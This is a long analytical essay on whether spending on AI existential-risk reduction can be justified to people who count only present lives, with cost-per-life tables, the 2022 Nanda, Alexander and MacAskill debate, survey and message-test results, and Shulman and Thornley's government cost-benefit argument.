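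The table gives the cost per present life saved after this correction, under two assumptions about what money can achieve. The first, from Lifland, is that $3 billion in total removes a hundredth of the risk. The second, from Lewis, is that removing a hundredth of the risk requires $1 billion every year until the danger has passed.

| Total AI risk | $3 billion in total, risk within 10 years | $3 billion in total, risk over 100 years | $1 billion a year, risk within 10 years | $1 billion a year, risk over 100 years |
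|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $3,900 | $11,500 | $13,000 | $385,000 |
| 10% | $390 | $1,150 | $1,300 | $38,500 |
| 30% | $130 | $385 | $430 | $12,800 |

If the risk is 10% or more and falls within ten years, AI safety saves lives more cheaply than GiveWell's top charities under either assumption. If the same risk is spread over a century, whether it does so depends on which assumption is right. At 1%, AI safety is at best about as cost-effective as the charities.

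If the danger is nearer, more of today's people will still be alive to benefit, which lowers the cost by a factor of about three. On Lewis's assumption, a donor also has to pay for only ten years of protection instead of 100. Counting years of life would widen the cost gap between nearer and later dangers, since the people who remain later in the century will be older as well as fewer. But some research may be impossible to finish in ten years, regardless of funding.

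Shulman and Thornley cite three published estimates of the risk: Ord's 10% over a century, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's more than 10% before 2070, and 5% from the median machine learning researcher in a survey. These estimates include the permanent disempowerment of humanity, which need not kill everyone, so using them as the probability that everyone dies makes AI safety look cheaper than it is. The ten-year columns are the most relevant for someone who agrees with 80,000 Hours that artificial general intelligence could plausibly arrive by 2030 and who expects the danger to come with it.

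When a risk is this large and near, someone can reject the total view and still choose AI safety over bednets. Karnofsky takes this position at the start of *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths prevented*. He was convinced that AI risk was important mostly because he thought it "really, really big and really, really neglected", and he was less sure about working on very small risks. The agreement between the two views also looks less suspicious here than Lewis feared, because the high probability of disaster makes prevention more valuable on both.

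A charity that saves lives for $5,000 each is a demanding comparison. US policymakers value a life at roughly $10 million, according to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (National Bureau of Economic Research), and all the costs in the table are far below that.

### What the money can achieve

The weakest input in all these calculations is the amount of risk that a given sum removes. In the discussion of *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, a reader described an earlier model they had helped build at the Centre for Effective Altruism. It assumed that 10,000 researchers working for ten years, each costing £50,000 a year, would lower existential risk by one percentage point. That made the cost about £2 per year of healthy life, thousands of times less than Lewis's mean. The reader now thought the figure should be at least 10 to 100 times higher.

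Another reader had argued in 2017 that $1 billion of safety research could reduce the risk of AI killing everyone within 50 years from 10% to 9.9%, which works out to $125 per life saved. One of Lifland's readers objected that there was no evidence that $250 billion would reduce biological risk by 1%, and that the true figure could be 0.1% or 50%.

The wording of an estimate can also change the result. Lifland couldn't tell whether the 1% in the 80,000 Hours estimate meant a hundredth of the existing risk or a whole percentage point, and he chose the first. With a 10% risk, the second reading would cut his cost for AI from $375 to $37.50.

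The 2025 exchange in the comments on *Talking about longtermism isn't very important* shows how much the cost per life depends on these guesses. The commenter who put it at about $9,000 per present life said he had done the calculation with "Carl", so he is presumably Elliott Thornley, Carl Shulman's co-author. In their chapter, Thornley and Shulman propose a $400 billion package of measures and estimate that it would cut the risk of a global catastrophe over ten years by half a percentage point. If the catastrophe would otherwise kill everyone in a population of just under 9 billion, the package saves about 45 million lives in expectation, at $8,900 each, which appears to be the source of the $9,000 figure. But they define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. With 5 billion deaths, the cost would be $16,000 per life.

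The reply's figure of $325 per life is based on a Manhattan Project for AI safety that costs $26 billion and reduces risk by one percentage point. Shulman and Thornley's package costs $800 billion per percentage point, about 30 times as much. If $26 billion removed only a hundredth of a 10% risk, or 0.1 percentage points, the cost would rise to $3,250 per life, close to GiveWell's estimate for vitamin A supplements.

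The two commenters were also estimating the cost of different kinds of work. Shulman and Thornley itemise about $320 billion of their package, with roughly $300 billion for preventing pandemics and at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance. Their average is therefore a poor guide to the cost of AI safety alone, which the $325 estimate covers.

Even if early spending is very effective, later spending may not be. One of Lifland's readers, who had written about the question for 80,000 Hours's newsletter, expected the world to spend at least tens of billions of dollars on existential risk over the following decades. They guessed that a donation made at that point would achieve 10 to 100 times less than one made within the first billion dollars of spending. Applying that guess to Lifland's figure for AI gives a cost per life of $3,750 to $37,500, which ranges from slightly less than the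 cost for global health to about eight times as much.

The same reader thought that returns might fall roughly logarithmically, so that each doubling of total spending removes the same amount of risk. After a tenfold increase in spending, the next dollar would then remove only a tenth as much risk. Like the diminishing returns that Karnofsky described, this is a weaker objection to early grants than to later ones. According to the newsletter, the world was then spending less than $300 million a year on the highest priorities for reducing existential risk.

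### Who counts as alive today

Counting only people alive at the time of the decision makes later spending less attractive, because those people will be older. A reader of Lewis's post calculated that starting the same project ten years later would raise its cost from about $9,000 to $12,000 per year of life saved. The loss is small over short periods. Shulman and Thornley estimate that if the United States prevented a catastrophe in 2035, about 80% of the years of American life saved would belong to people already alive in 2025.

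But few people would accept the implications of giving no weight to the remaining 20%. *Common-sense cases where "hypothetical future people" matter* gives the examples of a project to help kindergarten pupils in 2028 and another to protect floodplain residents in 2042. Many of the people who would benefit did not exist when governments had to consider the projects. A donor who ignores such people to avoid longtermism must also put less value on much ordinary public policy.

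Lewis also considered the wider person-affecting view, which counts people born before the disaster. On this view, setting a bomb to explode in a thousand years is wrong because of the people it will kill. The value of preventing extinction therefore hardly falls as today's population dies and is replaced.

One of Lewis's readers raised the non-identity problem. A large project to prevent extinction changes who is later born, so someone who holds the wider view must care about how many people a disaster kills, whoever they turn out to be. Lewis agreed that this was hard to work out in detail, but he thought most people with person-affecting sympathies would rather face that difficulty than accept that a bomb does no harm if it goes off late enough.

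He also assumed that death is bad because of the good years it takes away, which some readers questioned. Followers of Epicurus hold that death is not bad for the person who dies, because that person no longer exists. If they are right and only existing people count, a painless extinction would harm nobody, and the main reason to prevent a more violent one would be the suffering it caused. But their view also removes most of the usual case for saving children from malaria, so this objection does little to favour bednets over preventing extinction.

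### The comparison with animal welfare

Animal welfare may be a stronger competitor for a donor's money than global health. Lifland estimated that spending $450 on it could do as much good as saving a human life, which is close to his figure for AI. The estimate depends on how much a chicken's suffering matters compared with a human's, and his source assumed that moral weight is proportional to the number of neurons. One reader thought this gave chickens close to the lowest plausible weight. Another gave each chicken twice the weight of a human and concluded that campaigns for better conditions on farms were 10,000 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's recommended charities.

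A donor who counts only beings alive today can't use these figures. Farmed chickens live between 40 days and two years, and farms usually introduce better housing for a later flock, so nearly all the birds a campaign helps have not yet hatched when the donor pays for it.

The asymmetry is one such view, because it counts future misery in full. For someone who holds it, animal welfare is a serious alternative to AI safety. However, human extinction would end factory farming, so including animals could make extinction look good on this view. Lewis replied that farming destroys wild habitats and may reduce the total number of animals, so human extinction might lead to millions of years of additional suffering in the wild. He did not claim to know which effect was larger.

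*Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross-Cause Fund* describes a new fund that tries to account for such judgments together. Before dividing donations among health, animals and catastrophic risks, the fund's staff modelled different moral weights for animals, discount rates for the future and uncertainty about AI.

### Disasters that leave survivors

If only people alive today count, a disaster that kills 90% of 8 billion people is nine tenths as bad as extinction. Other things being equal, a donor should pay more to prevent the 90% disaster if it is more than about 11% likelier than extinction. On the total view, preventing extinction could still take priority even if extinction were thousands of times less likely, as long as the survivors of the smaller disaster would recover.

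Nuclear war shows how this affects Lifland's ranking. He assumed a 40% chance of a war this century that would kill 5 billion people on average but usually leave enough survivors for civilisation to recover. If $25 billion removes a hundredth of that risk, saving a life costs $1,250, only slightly more than his figure of $1,000 for biological threats. He said he was assuming money would be equally effective against both dangers, but his biological figure implies that removing a hundredth of the biological risk costs only $2.4 billion. At that price, preventing nuclear war would save a life for $120, less than a third of the cost for AI.

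Much of the work that prevents extinction also prevents smaller disasters. Stopping a dangerous pathogen from escaping a laboratory, for example, could prevent anything from a local outbreak to the death of everyone. Since smaller disasters are much more likely, one of Lewis's readers expected that counting them would increase the value of the work perhaps tenfold. Lewis's mean cost would then fall from $9,200 to $920 per year of life.

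The choice between the two views matters more for refuges. A sealed shelter that allows a few thousand people to survive a pandemic and rebuild might save nearly all the value of the future on the total view, but almost everyone alive today would still die. Someone who counts only present lives would instead fund vaccines or better laboratory safety. The difference may matter less for AI. Another of Lifland's readers, who favoured work on helping civilisation recover from disasters, thought an AI catastrophe was much more likely to kill either nearly everyone or nearly nobody. If so, there would be few survivors for a refuge to help, and donors with either view would have reason to concentrate on preventing the catastrophe.

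## The 2022 dispute over whether to argue from future generations

By early 2022, effective altruists could explain their work on AI risk by pointing to the vast number of people who might live later, or by warning that AI might kill everyone within a few decades. Lewis had already estimated how much preventing extinction is worth to a donor who counts only people alive today. The new dispute was about which argument to give newcomers, and it began as longtermism was becoming central to the movement's public image. The FTX Future Fund opened that February, and MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, which argues for longtermism, was due in August.

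### Nanda and Alexander: leave out the philosophy

Neel Nanda argued in his blog post *Post 45* (2022) that most of what the movement recommends is justified if AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime and biological threats have at least a 0.1% chance. With 8 billion people alive, those thresholds amount to 80 million and 8 million expected deaths.

Nanda had recently joined the AI company Anthropic and worked full-time on AI safety. He was highly sceptical of total utilitarianism, had some sympathy for person-affecting views, and cared much less about people in the distant future than about people alive today. He thought these disagreements with other effective altruists made almost no important difference to what he should do.

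Nanda objected that introductory talks and courses often brought in strong longtermism or the argument from astronomical waste. He thought the claim that AI might kill everyone was already strange, and that each further premise gave listeners another chance to reject the argument. His own short version is that evolution produced general intelligence even though brains use a lot of energy and have to fit through the birth canal, so people can plausibly build something more intelligent. He argued that it is hard to give such a system the right objective, and that one that can plan may have reasons to seek power whatever its objective is. He estimated the risk at 10% to 20%.

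A risk can exceed a threshold without anyone being able to reduce it. Lifland noted that Nanda neither estimated how much the work would achieve nor compared it numerically with other causes. Nanda pointed out that people expect bridges and planes to fail far less often than once in a thousand times, whether or not they believe in maximising expected value. That is a good reason to take a 1% risk seriously, but engineers know how to make bridges safer, whereas researchers know much less about how to make advanced AI safe.

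The blogger Scott Alexander made much the same case in April. He had read Nanda's 11 February post, and later apologised for not realising how closely his own resembled it. In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, Alexander (2022) cited a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and 50% by 2052. He concluded that AI might kill any reader under about 50, along with everyone they knew. Yet many discussions of the danger began by asking whether people in the year 30,000 matter as much as people today.

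Alexander thought that leaving future generations out of the argument would focus objections on whether there really is a high chance that everyone will die soon, which he saw as the point that most needed discussion. It would also protect effective altruists from the charge that they neglect people who are suffering now. He thought philosophers whose real motive is longtermism should still say so.

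Alexander's advice assumed that concern for the present and concern for the far future rarely lead to different decisions. He described an exception in which we can either save a billion people from poverty for certain or take a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all 10 billion people then alive. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives to someone who counts only the present, but a longtermist would strongly prefer to try to prevent the war. Alexander thought such choices almost never occur, because nobody can lift a billion people out of poverty with certainty.

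He also considered reducing extinction risk by one in a million, which would save 7,000 present lives in expectation. He estimated that saving that many lives through charities like those GiveWell recommends would cost $30 million, and thought that the same amount spent on preventing extinction could probably reduce the risk by much more than one in a million. Lifland doubted this. A reduction of one in a million for $30 million is the same rate as one in 10,000 for $3 billion. A proposed fund aimed to achieve the larger reduction for between $100 million and $1 billion, so even its target was only three to 30 times better. Lifland thought the estimates were too uncertain for a threefold difference to mean much.

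In the discussion of Lifland's post, Alexander replied that ordinary people would not choose between their families' survival and bigger cages for chickens by comparing such figures. He added that his own longtermism rested on the idea that human extinction would be "extra bad", even compared with many billions of deaths. Ord and Frick gave similar reasons for valuing humanity's survival without adding up future lives. Lifland answered that the pitch would be more honest if it included Alexander's belief about extinction, which his original post had left out. Because the pitch might lead some people to dedicate their careers to the problem, Lifland thought it especially important that their reasons be coherent.

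### MacAskill's reply

MacAskill responded in a long comment below Alexander's post. He preferred to promote longtermism rather than strong longtermism, because he was more confident of the weaker claim and thought it usually supported the same actions. He was happy for people to talk about existential risk too, and suggested promoting both ideas to see how each caught on.

But he was nervous about any plan that promoted something other than what its supporters fundamentally believed. If circumstances change, people who share the goal can look for another way to reach it, while people who know only the means may carry on regardless or give up. One of his examples was telling people to eat less meat for their health. People who follow that advice may replace beef with chicken, which is worse for animals because it takes many more chickens than cows to produce the same amount of meat.

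MacAskill thought that any agreement about AI between the two views was fragile. If AI progress slowed and the danger no longer seemed near, people who had joined out of fear might leave, while longtermists would look for the next best way to help future generations. People worried only about extinction might also overlook the possibility that AI does what its developers want but makes poor values permanent. He believed that much of the future's expected value would be lost this way.

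He also worried about people who care only about the present generation. Once they learn how much AI could do for them, perhaps even letting them live forever in digital form, they might want it to arrive faster if they think the risk is small by comparison. Bostrom described this conflict between safety and speed in 2003. People alive today may die before the technology arrives, so delay matters far more if only they count. An appeal to the listener's own survival can therefore become an argument for speed. This is a more serious problem for Alexander's approach than any doubt about how audiences will react, because people could accept the argument and still conclude that AI should arrive sooner.

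Nanda answered that people must accept the arguments about AI before they can do useful work on AI risk, so starting with longtermism only adds a step. He thought very few people who accepted that AI might well kill everyone would choose another problem because they gave no weight to future people. He also feared that talk of 10³⁰ future lives would drive away people who agreed with the practical conclusions. He doubted that gradual efforts to change society's values would matter much, because advanced AI was perhaps less than 20 years away.

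One objection in *Simplify EA pitches to “holy shit, x-risk”*, the EA Forum version of Nanda's post, was that his pitch ignored the many effective altruists who work on other problems. Nanda accepted the criticism, but said that most people who design introductory courses are longtermists who already want more people to work on existential risk. He had already worried that a similar pitch in the movement's early days might have created a campaign against global poverty that never considered longtermism, and that a movement based on his pitch might miss the next important cause.

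Other readers of Alexander's post pointed out that his approach replaces a disputed moral premise with a disputed forecast. A longtermist can still make preventing an AI catastrophe the top priority if its chance in the next 30 years is only one in 1,000. Someone concerned with the present would usually need a higher probability, and one reader thought most arguments for a higher figure were brittle. Another, who often spoke to newcomers, found them more willing to take longtermism seriously than the idea that AI might kill them.

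One reader who taught introductory courses avoided both difficulties by converting the risk into deaths per year. A 10% chance of extinction over a century is roughly one in 1,000 each year, or about 7 million expected deaths annually, 17 times as many as malaria causes. A 1% chance gives 700,000 deaths a year, and a 0.1% chance gives 70,000, which this reader considered serious but not worth as many resources. The method makes small probabilities easier to grasp and helps identify how low the risk must be before concern for people alive today no longer makes AI a priority. However, it doesn't account for how much anyone can reduce the risk.

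### Does the idea of existential risk assume longtermism?

In April 2022, Future Matters, a newsletter about longtermism, objected that Alexander's preferred term, "existential risk", and the one he wanted to avoid, "longtermism", both express the belief that most of what ultimately matters is in the far future. An existential risk is by definition a threat to humanity's long-term potential. "Existential risk" emphasizes the threats, many of which are near, while "longtermism" emphasizes what would be lost.

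That correctly explains why philosophers introduced the term. But a definition only identifies a class of events, and people can have different reasons for wanting to prevent them. Extinction is one of these events, and someone who counts only people alive today can oppose it because it would kill them. Alexander was writing about extinction, so he could have answered the objection by calling the danger "extinction risk".

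The objection is stronger when the catastrophe kills nobody. Suppose technology stops advancing forever and everyone goes on living about as well as people do now. Anyone who calls this a catastrophe must care about what later generations could have had. One of Alexander's readers also gave the examples of a stable totalitarian regime that arises more than a century from now and settlers who spread suffering wild animals through space. Neither would harm people alive today. A campaign against existential risk based only on the listener's own death therefore gives no reason to prevent such outcomes, although the regime fits the definition of existential risk and the spread of animal suffering may fit it too.

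### How people judge extinction

Whether a frightening forecast or a calculation about future lives persuades people is a separate question from whether it is correct. Alexander and MacAskill relied mostly on their impressions of what audiences would accept, but psychologists had already begun to test this in experiments.

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) used a version of Parfit's comparison that asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Participants who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference was greater, the one between the first two outcomes or the one between the last two. Choosing the second means judging extinction uniquely bad, as Parfit did.

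The researchers randomly assigned participants to different versions of the question. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them. A third version reminded participants that humanity could have a long future if it did not go extinct, even after a catastrophe that killed 80% of people. In the last, survivors would go on to have a very long future that was better than the present in every way. The table shows the percentage who judged extinction uniquely bad, among those who gave the expected ranking.

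| Version of the question | 1,251 British participants | 855 US participants | 196 Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further information | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras in place of people | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| Sterilisation in place of death | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| Very long and very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

When given no further information, most people think mainly of the immediate victims, as Alexander's pitch assumes. But a short reminder about the future more than doubled the British figure, which suggests that many people had overlooked the long term rather than rejected its importance. Concern for future people may not explain the whole increase, because the reminder also made clear that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe.

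Even the last version does not show that participants accept the total view, because they were told that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, which gave Parfit's second group a reason to agree with him. In a separate study of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues asked whether the world becomes better when a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the midpoint of 4. Higher answers to this population ethics question were weakly correlated with considering extinction bad, at 0.22. Expecting a good future was much more strongly correlated with considering extinction bad, at 0.51.

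A further study tested 71 people who work to reduce existential risk. They consistently found extinction uniquely bad, though most of the public did not. This supports MacAskill's warning that people who know a set of ideas well have trouble imagining how those ideas sound to a newcomer.

Newer evidence suggests that Nanda's thresholds would not be enough to persuade most people either. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 185 Americans and 143 people in China how likely humanity is to die out this century. The median answer was 5% in the United States and 15% in China, though the difference was not statistically significant. About three quarters of participants in each country said at least 1%. But the median American said extinction would have to be 30% likely before preventing it should become society's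 very highest priority, and the median Chinese participant said 40%.

The answers also depended on whether people had to make a trade-off. When the question mentioned no other problems, 63% of the Americans agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the very highest priority. A separate group of 251 Americans ranked it against seven other goals and on average placed it below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but above transport and car crashes.

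Coleman and colleagues then tried to change these priorities. In a study of 1,000 Americans, they first asked some participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be before preventing it became the highest priority. Answering this question lowered the median probability participants required for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but it did not significantly change how they would divide resources between extinction and other problems. The researchers also tested a 10 to 15 minute lesson on multiplying probabilities by consequences with 568 people, and it had no effect on priorities either. Convincing someone that a risk exceeds 1% may therefore do little to change what they want governments to do, even though most people already say that extinction would be bad. However, these were brief online exercises, while Nanda had in mind conversations with interested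 listeners who could ask questions and spend hours reading.

### Message tests and polls

MacAskill also reported that tests of messages by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that the educated public reacted similarly well to longtermism and existential risk. Of the three best messages, one was about pandemics and other threats to humanity's long-term future, one described the odds of a disaster affecting the listener's children or grandchildren as uncomfortably high, and one was about securing a good future for later descendants. Rethink had not tested a message specifically about AI, but when it asked how much governments should prepare for each of about ten risks, AI came last.

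A reader of Alexander's post could not find these results on Rethink's website and asked for a link. The reader also thought that the first two messages emphasised risk much more than longtermism, so their success supported Alexander's argument. None of the three messages mentioned people living thousands of years from now.

In November 2024, Rethink Priorities published three pilot studies. In one, about 2,100 US adults rated terms used in effective altruism, descriptions of them, or both together. Longtermism did worse than the others in every version, while global catastrophic risk reduction was among the more popular terms. In another, about 1,200 UK adults rated names and descriptions together on a scale from 1 to 7. AI safety averaged 6.00, global catastrophic risk reduction 5.95 and longtermism 4.75. A person picked at random would have about a 78% chance of rating AI safety above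 longtermism.

These results support Alexander's advice on what to emphasise, though longtermism's score of 4.75 is still on the positive side of the scale. Rethink Priorities advised against relying heavily on the pilots. Its description of longtermism was abstract and mentioned effects hundreds or thousands of years away, while its description of catastrophic risk listed pandemics, nuclear war and other familiar dangers. A different description of longtermism might have scored higher.

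The pilots also did not test Alexander's blunt warning that AI could kill the listener. In the third study, about 1,400 US adults saw either a moderate or a more controversial description of several causes. For AI, the moderate version described making it safe through research and regulation, while the controversial version mentioned human extinction. Across the causes, people generally liked the controversial versions less, though there was no clear difference for pandemics. The popularity of AI safety in Britain may therefore depend on not making the danger sound too dramatic.

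Predicting such results is difficult, as MacAskill had said. Rethink Priorities asked users of a forecasting site to guess six of its findings, and they got only two right. For example, they wrongly expected the British public to prefer effective giving to AI safety. Open Philanthropy, which helped pay for the pilots, describes a grant of $88,240 for such experiments on its page *Rethink Priorities Effective Altruism Brand Strategy Research*.

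Polls about future people themselves have been less encouraging for longtermists. SoGive, a group that analyses charities, commissioned a study from Rethink Priorities and repeated some questions with a nationally representative sample. According to *Older people may place less moral value on the far future*, between 47% and 61% of respondents favoured prioritising people alive now, while between 18% and 34% favoured treating future people as equal. Older people were more likely to favour the present. Respondents to *The long-term future*, a survey with more positive results, read two articles favourable to longtermism before giving their opinions. One critic pointed out that the survey therefore measured opinions held just after reading such articles, which may not last.

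Effective altruists themselves are divided on longtermism. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that people active in the movement considered AI risk less promising than global health or animal welfare. Around 35% of them disagreed that the movement's recent shift towards longtermism was positive, and 30% agreed. Rethink Priorities replied that in its own larger surveys, global poverty ranked only slightly ahead of AI risk, animal welfare ranked well behind both, and the most engaged members favoured longtermist causes. The smaller survey's team answered that nearly all its respondents were highly engaged too.

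Survey rankings of causes cannot show how many of these people accept longtermism. Nanda would rank AI risk first, so he could look like a longtermist, although he rejects most of the philosophy.

### The argument in 2025

The dispute resumed after a collection of academic essays on longtermism appeared in 2025 and the EA Forum held a writing contest about it. *Talking about longtermism isn't very important* repeated the argument that AI could be the most likely cause of a reader's early death, and extended it beyond introductions for newcomers. Its author thought that even committed effective altruists should spend less time debating whether longtermism is true and instead ask which actions will have predictable, lasting good effects, a question that depends more on facts than on ethics.

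She allowed one exception. Work to improve the quality of the far future, as opposed to ensuring that humanity reaches it, probably does need longtermism to justify making it a key priority. In the comments she added that the most plausible alternative to longtermism is to give future people's interests somewhat less weight the later they live, rather than to ignore them completely. She thought that reducing existential risk would usually still look worthwhile at a low discount rate.

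The commenter who credited longtermist writing for Open Philanthropy's work on AI safety also said that, in his experience, longtermists make up most of the people who try to think clearly about how strange a world with advanced AI could become. He believed that AI safety researchers who lack this habit often do less useful work, even when they are skilled and well motivated. On this view, longtermist philosophy can be valuable even if a researcher could justify the same job without it.

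The author agreed that longtermism had motivated many people, but she thought there was a 10% to 40% chance that it had also driven away people less interested in philosophy who would have done valuable work. Neither side had data on this. The commenter could point to researchers he knew, but people who lost interest after hearing about the year 30,000 are much harder to count. Nanda's career shows that someone can do the work without accepting the philosophy, but not that the field would have grown as it did without longtermists. Nanda also wrote that spending time with effective altruists made AI safety feel much more motivating.

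Another commenter predicted that longtermism would matter more in future. The commenter argued that governments and companies do less to prevent catastrophes than even their concern for the present would justify, so longtermists and other people can support many of the same cheap measures. If those institutions began to act more sensibly, perhaps within a few decades, longtermists would have to concentrate on goals that few others share, such as ensuring that the future is large and does not spread wild animal suffering to other planets. A different commenter thought that some effective altruists already need longtermism, because they believe animal suffering makes the near future bad on balance and only the hope of a much better distant future gives them a reason to want humanity to survive.

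It is less clear what distinctively longtermist work would involve. *Why haven't we seen a promising longtermist intervention yet?*, a post from December 2025, complains that longtermism is too philosophical and impractical, and rejects the common charge that it is dangerously radical. *Talking about longtermism isn't very important* says that some projects will probably need longtermism, but that others might turn out to be things people recommend anyway, such as strengthening institutions and preventing too much power from falling into a few hands.

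## Cost-benefit analysis: the case for government action without future generations

Governments have far more money than charitable donors, and they already have a method, cost-benefit analysis, for deciding how much of it to spend on saving lives. It converts a policy's effects into money and compares the total with the policy's cost. Executive orders have required US agencies to do this for major regulations since the Reagan administration, and courts have struck down rules when agencies paid too little attention to the results. Carl Shulman, Elliott Thornley and the Stanford economist Charles Jones have applied the method to disasters that could kill most or all of humanity. They conclude that the United States should spend much more on preventing them, even if future generations are given no weight.

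### Putting a price on small risks of death

The calculations depend on the value of a statistical life, the sum a government will spend to prevent one expected death. Economists estimate it from what people will pay to avoid small risks. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and the lower risk would prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

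European agencies tend to ask people how much they would pay for a lower risk of death. US agencies rely mainly on studies of how much more workers earn in dangerous jobs. Shulman and Thornley use the US Department of Transportation's 2021 figures for the value of a statistical life, which range from about $7 million to $16.5 million, with a central value of $11.8 million.

Cost-benefit analysis counts only people whose risk of death changes, so a happy person who is never born adds nothing to the total. It also gives less weight to later benefits. The White House office that reviews regulations tells agencies to use discount rates of 3% and 7% a year. At 7%, preventing a death ten years from now is worth about half as much as preventing one today, and preventing one a century from now is worth about a thousandth as much. In practice, the method therefore comes close to counting only people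 alive today.

### A 1% chance of death in ten years

Shulman and Thornley published their argument on the EA Forum in March 2023. They start from Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years: a 10% existential risk from AI, a 3% existential risk from engineered pandemics and a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%.

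A constant risk of 1.85% per decade gives the same 17% over a century. A global catastrophe, as they define it, kills at least 5 billion people. The world has fewer than 9 billion, so each person's chance of dying in one this decade is at least 5/9 of 1.85%, or 1.03%. About 6% of Americans alive now will die of other causes during the decade, which lowers the average risk to roughly 1%. That is about ten times an American's risk of dying in a car accident.

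Some of these inputs don't measure exactly what the calculation needs. The AI estimate may be too high, because it includes permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. The pandemic estimate may be too low, because it leaves out disasters that kill billions but allow recovery. The 5% for nuclear war assumes that any full-scale war would kill 5 billion people, although Shulman expects a lower average toll. The danger from AI and pandemics could also come mostly after this decade. But the case for spending depends less on the total risk than on how much the money can reduce it.

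Most of Shulman and Thornley's ten-year, $400 billion package would go to pandemic protection, including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, and a network that monitors waterways and wastewater for new pathogens. The package also includes taking US missiles off hair-trigger alert, keeping AI systems out of nuclear command, and funding research on AI safety and governance.

They cautiously assume that all this would lower the chance of a global catastrophe during the decade by 0.1 percentage points. To defend this assumption, they ask readers to imagine an enormous set of worlds that differ only in the things we are uncertain about. They think it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one world in 1,000. This thought experiment makes the assumption easier to judge, but does not provide evidence for it.

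A reduction of 0.1 points lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 American lives in expectation, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each. If the government pays all the costs now and receives all the benefits in ten years, then at a discount rate of 7% the package is worth

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion.

The table shows how this result changes with other assumptions.

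| Reduction in risk | Value of a statistical life | Discount rate | Who counts | Benefit | Benefit divided by cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | $7 million | 7% | Americans alive in 2025 | $517 billion | 1.3 |
| 0.1 points | $7 million | 7% | All Americans in 2035 | $646 billion | 1.6 |
| 0.5 points | $7 million | 7% | All Americans in 2035 | $3.2 trillion | 8 |
| 0.5 points | $11.8 million | 3% | All Americans in 2035 | $8.05 trillion | 20 |

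Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is the better estimate. None of these figures includes lives saved in other countries or the benefit of preventing smaller disasters.

The pandemic measures can pass a cost-benefit test without any forecast of an unprecedented disaster. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad happens about once a century, its annual chance is about 1%. Reducing that chance by a fifth would be worth up to $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures would cost.

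AI safety spending has no comparable record of past disasters to support it, but it makes up at most $10 billion of the package. At $7 million per life and a 7% discount rate, it covers its cost if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by 1 in 65,000. If AI poses a constant risk totaling 10% over the century, the spending would have to remove about 1/700 of the decade's risk. If the risk is 100 times lower, it would have to remove about 15%.

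### Why strong longtermism overshoots

According to the Global Priorities Institute's page for their paper, Shulman has advised Open Philanthropy and Thornley worked at the institute. They nevertheless argue that democratic governments cannot base policy on the standard longtermist argument, because it would justify excessive sacrifices by people alive today. If the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming loss, almost any sacrifice that makes extinction slightly less likely is worthwhile.

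Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate is that 10¹⁴ people are still to come. If so, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million would save 100 million future lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, a government should be willing to spend $700 trillion on that reduction, more than 20 times what the United States produces in a year. Shulman and Thornley advise longtermists not to apply ordinary government spending thresholds to future lives in this way when they propose policies.

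Shulman and Thornley give examples of what a government might do if it took the argument literally. It could pay researchers large salaries to stop working on technologies that pose even a very small existential risk. It could build underground colonies whose residents would live permanently cut off from everyone else and train to rebuild civilisation. To pay for this, it would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and arts funding. Very strict regulation might also deprive people of cures for diseases. Shulman and Thornley call such a policy "democratically unacceptable", meaning that no democratic government could adopt and maintain it.

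They also argue that longtermists would gain little from such a policy, because a government that followed cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much. It would already pay for the best work on AI safety and pandemics, leaving less risk for further measures to remove. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. If safer laboratories halved the chance of an outbreak, they would remove half a percentage point of risk. But if the government had already halved the chance that an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, by detecting pathogens early, the same laboratories would remove only a quarter of a point.

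This is a good reason to expect diminishing returns, but it does not show how quickly they set in. The claim that the two policies reduce existential risk by almost the same amount depends on Shulman and Thornley's judgment that measures failing the cost-benefit test are also much less effective. The policies would certainly have different priorities. On Ord's figures, a full-scale nuclear war is about 50 times as likely as a nuclear war that causes an existential catastrophe, so cost-benefit analysis gives much more weight to preventing nuclear war than a longtermist ranking would.

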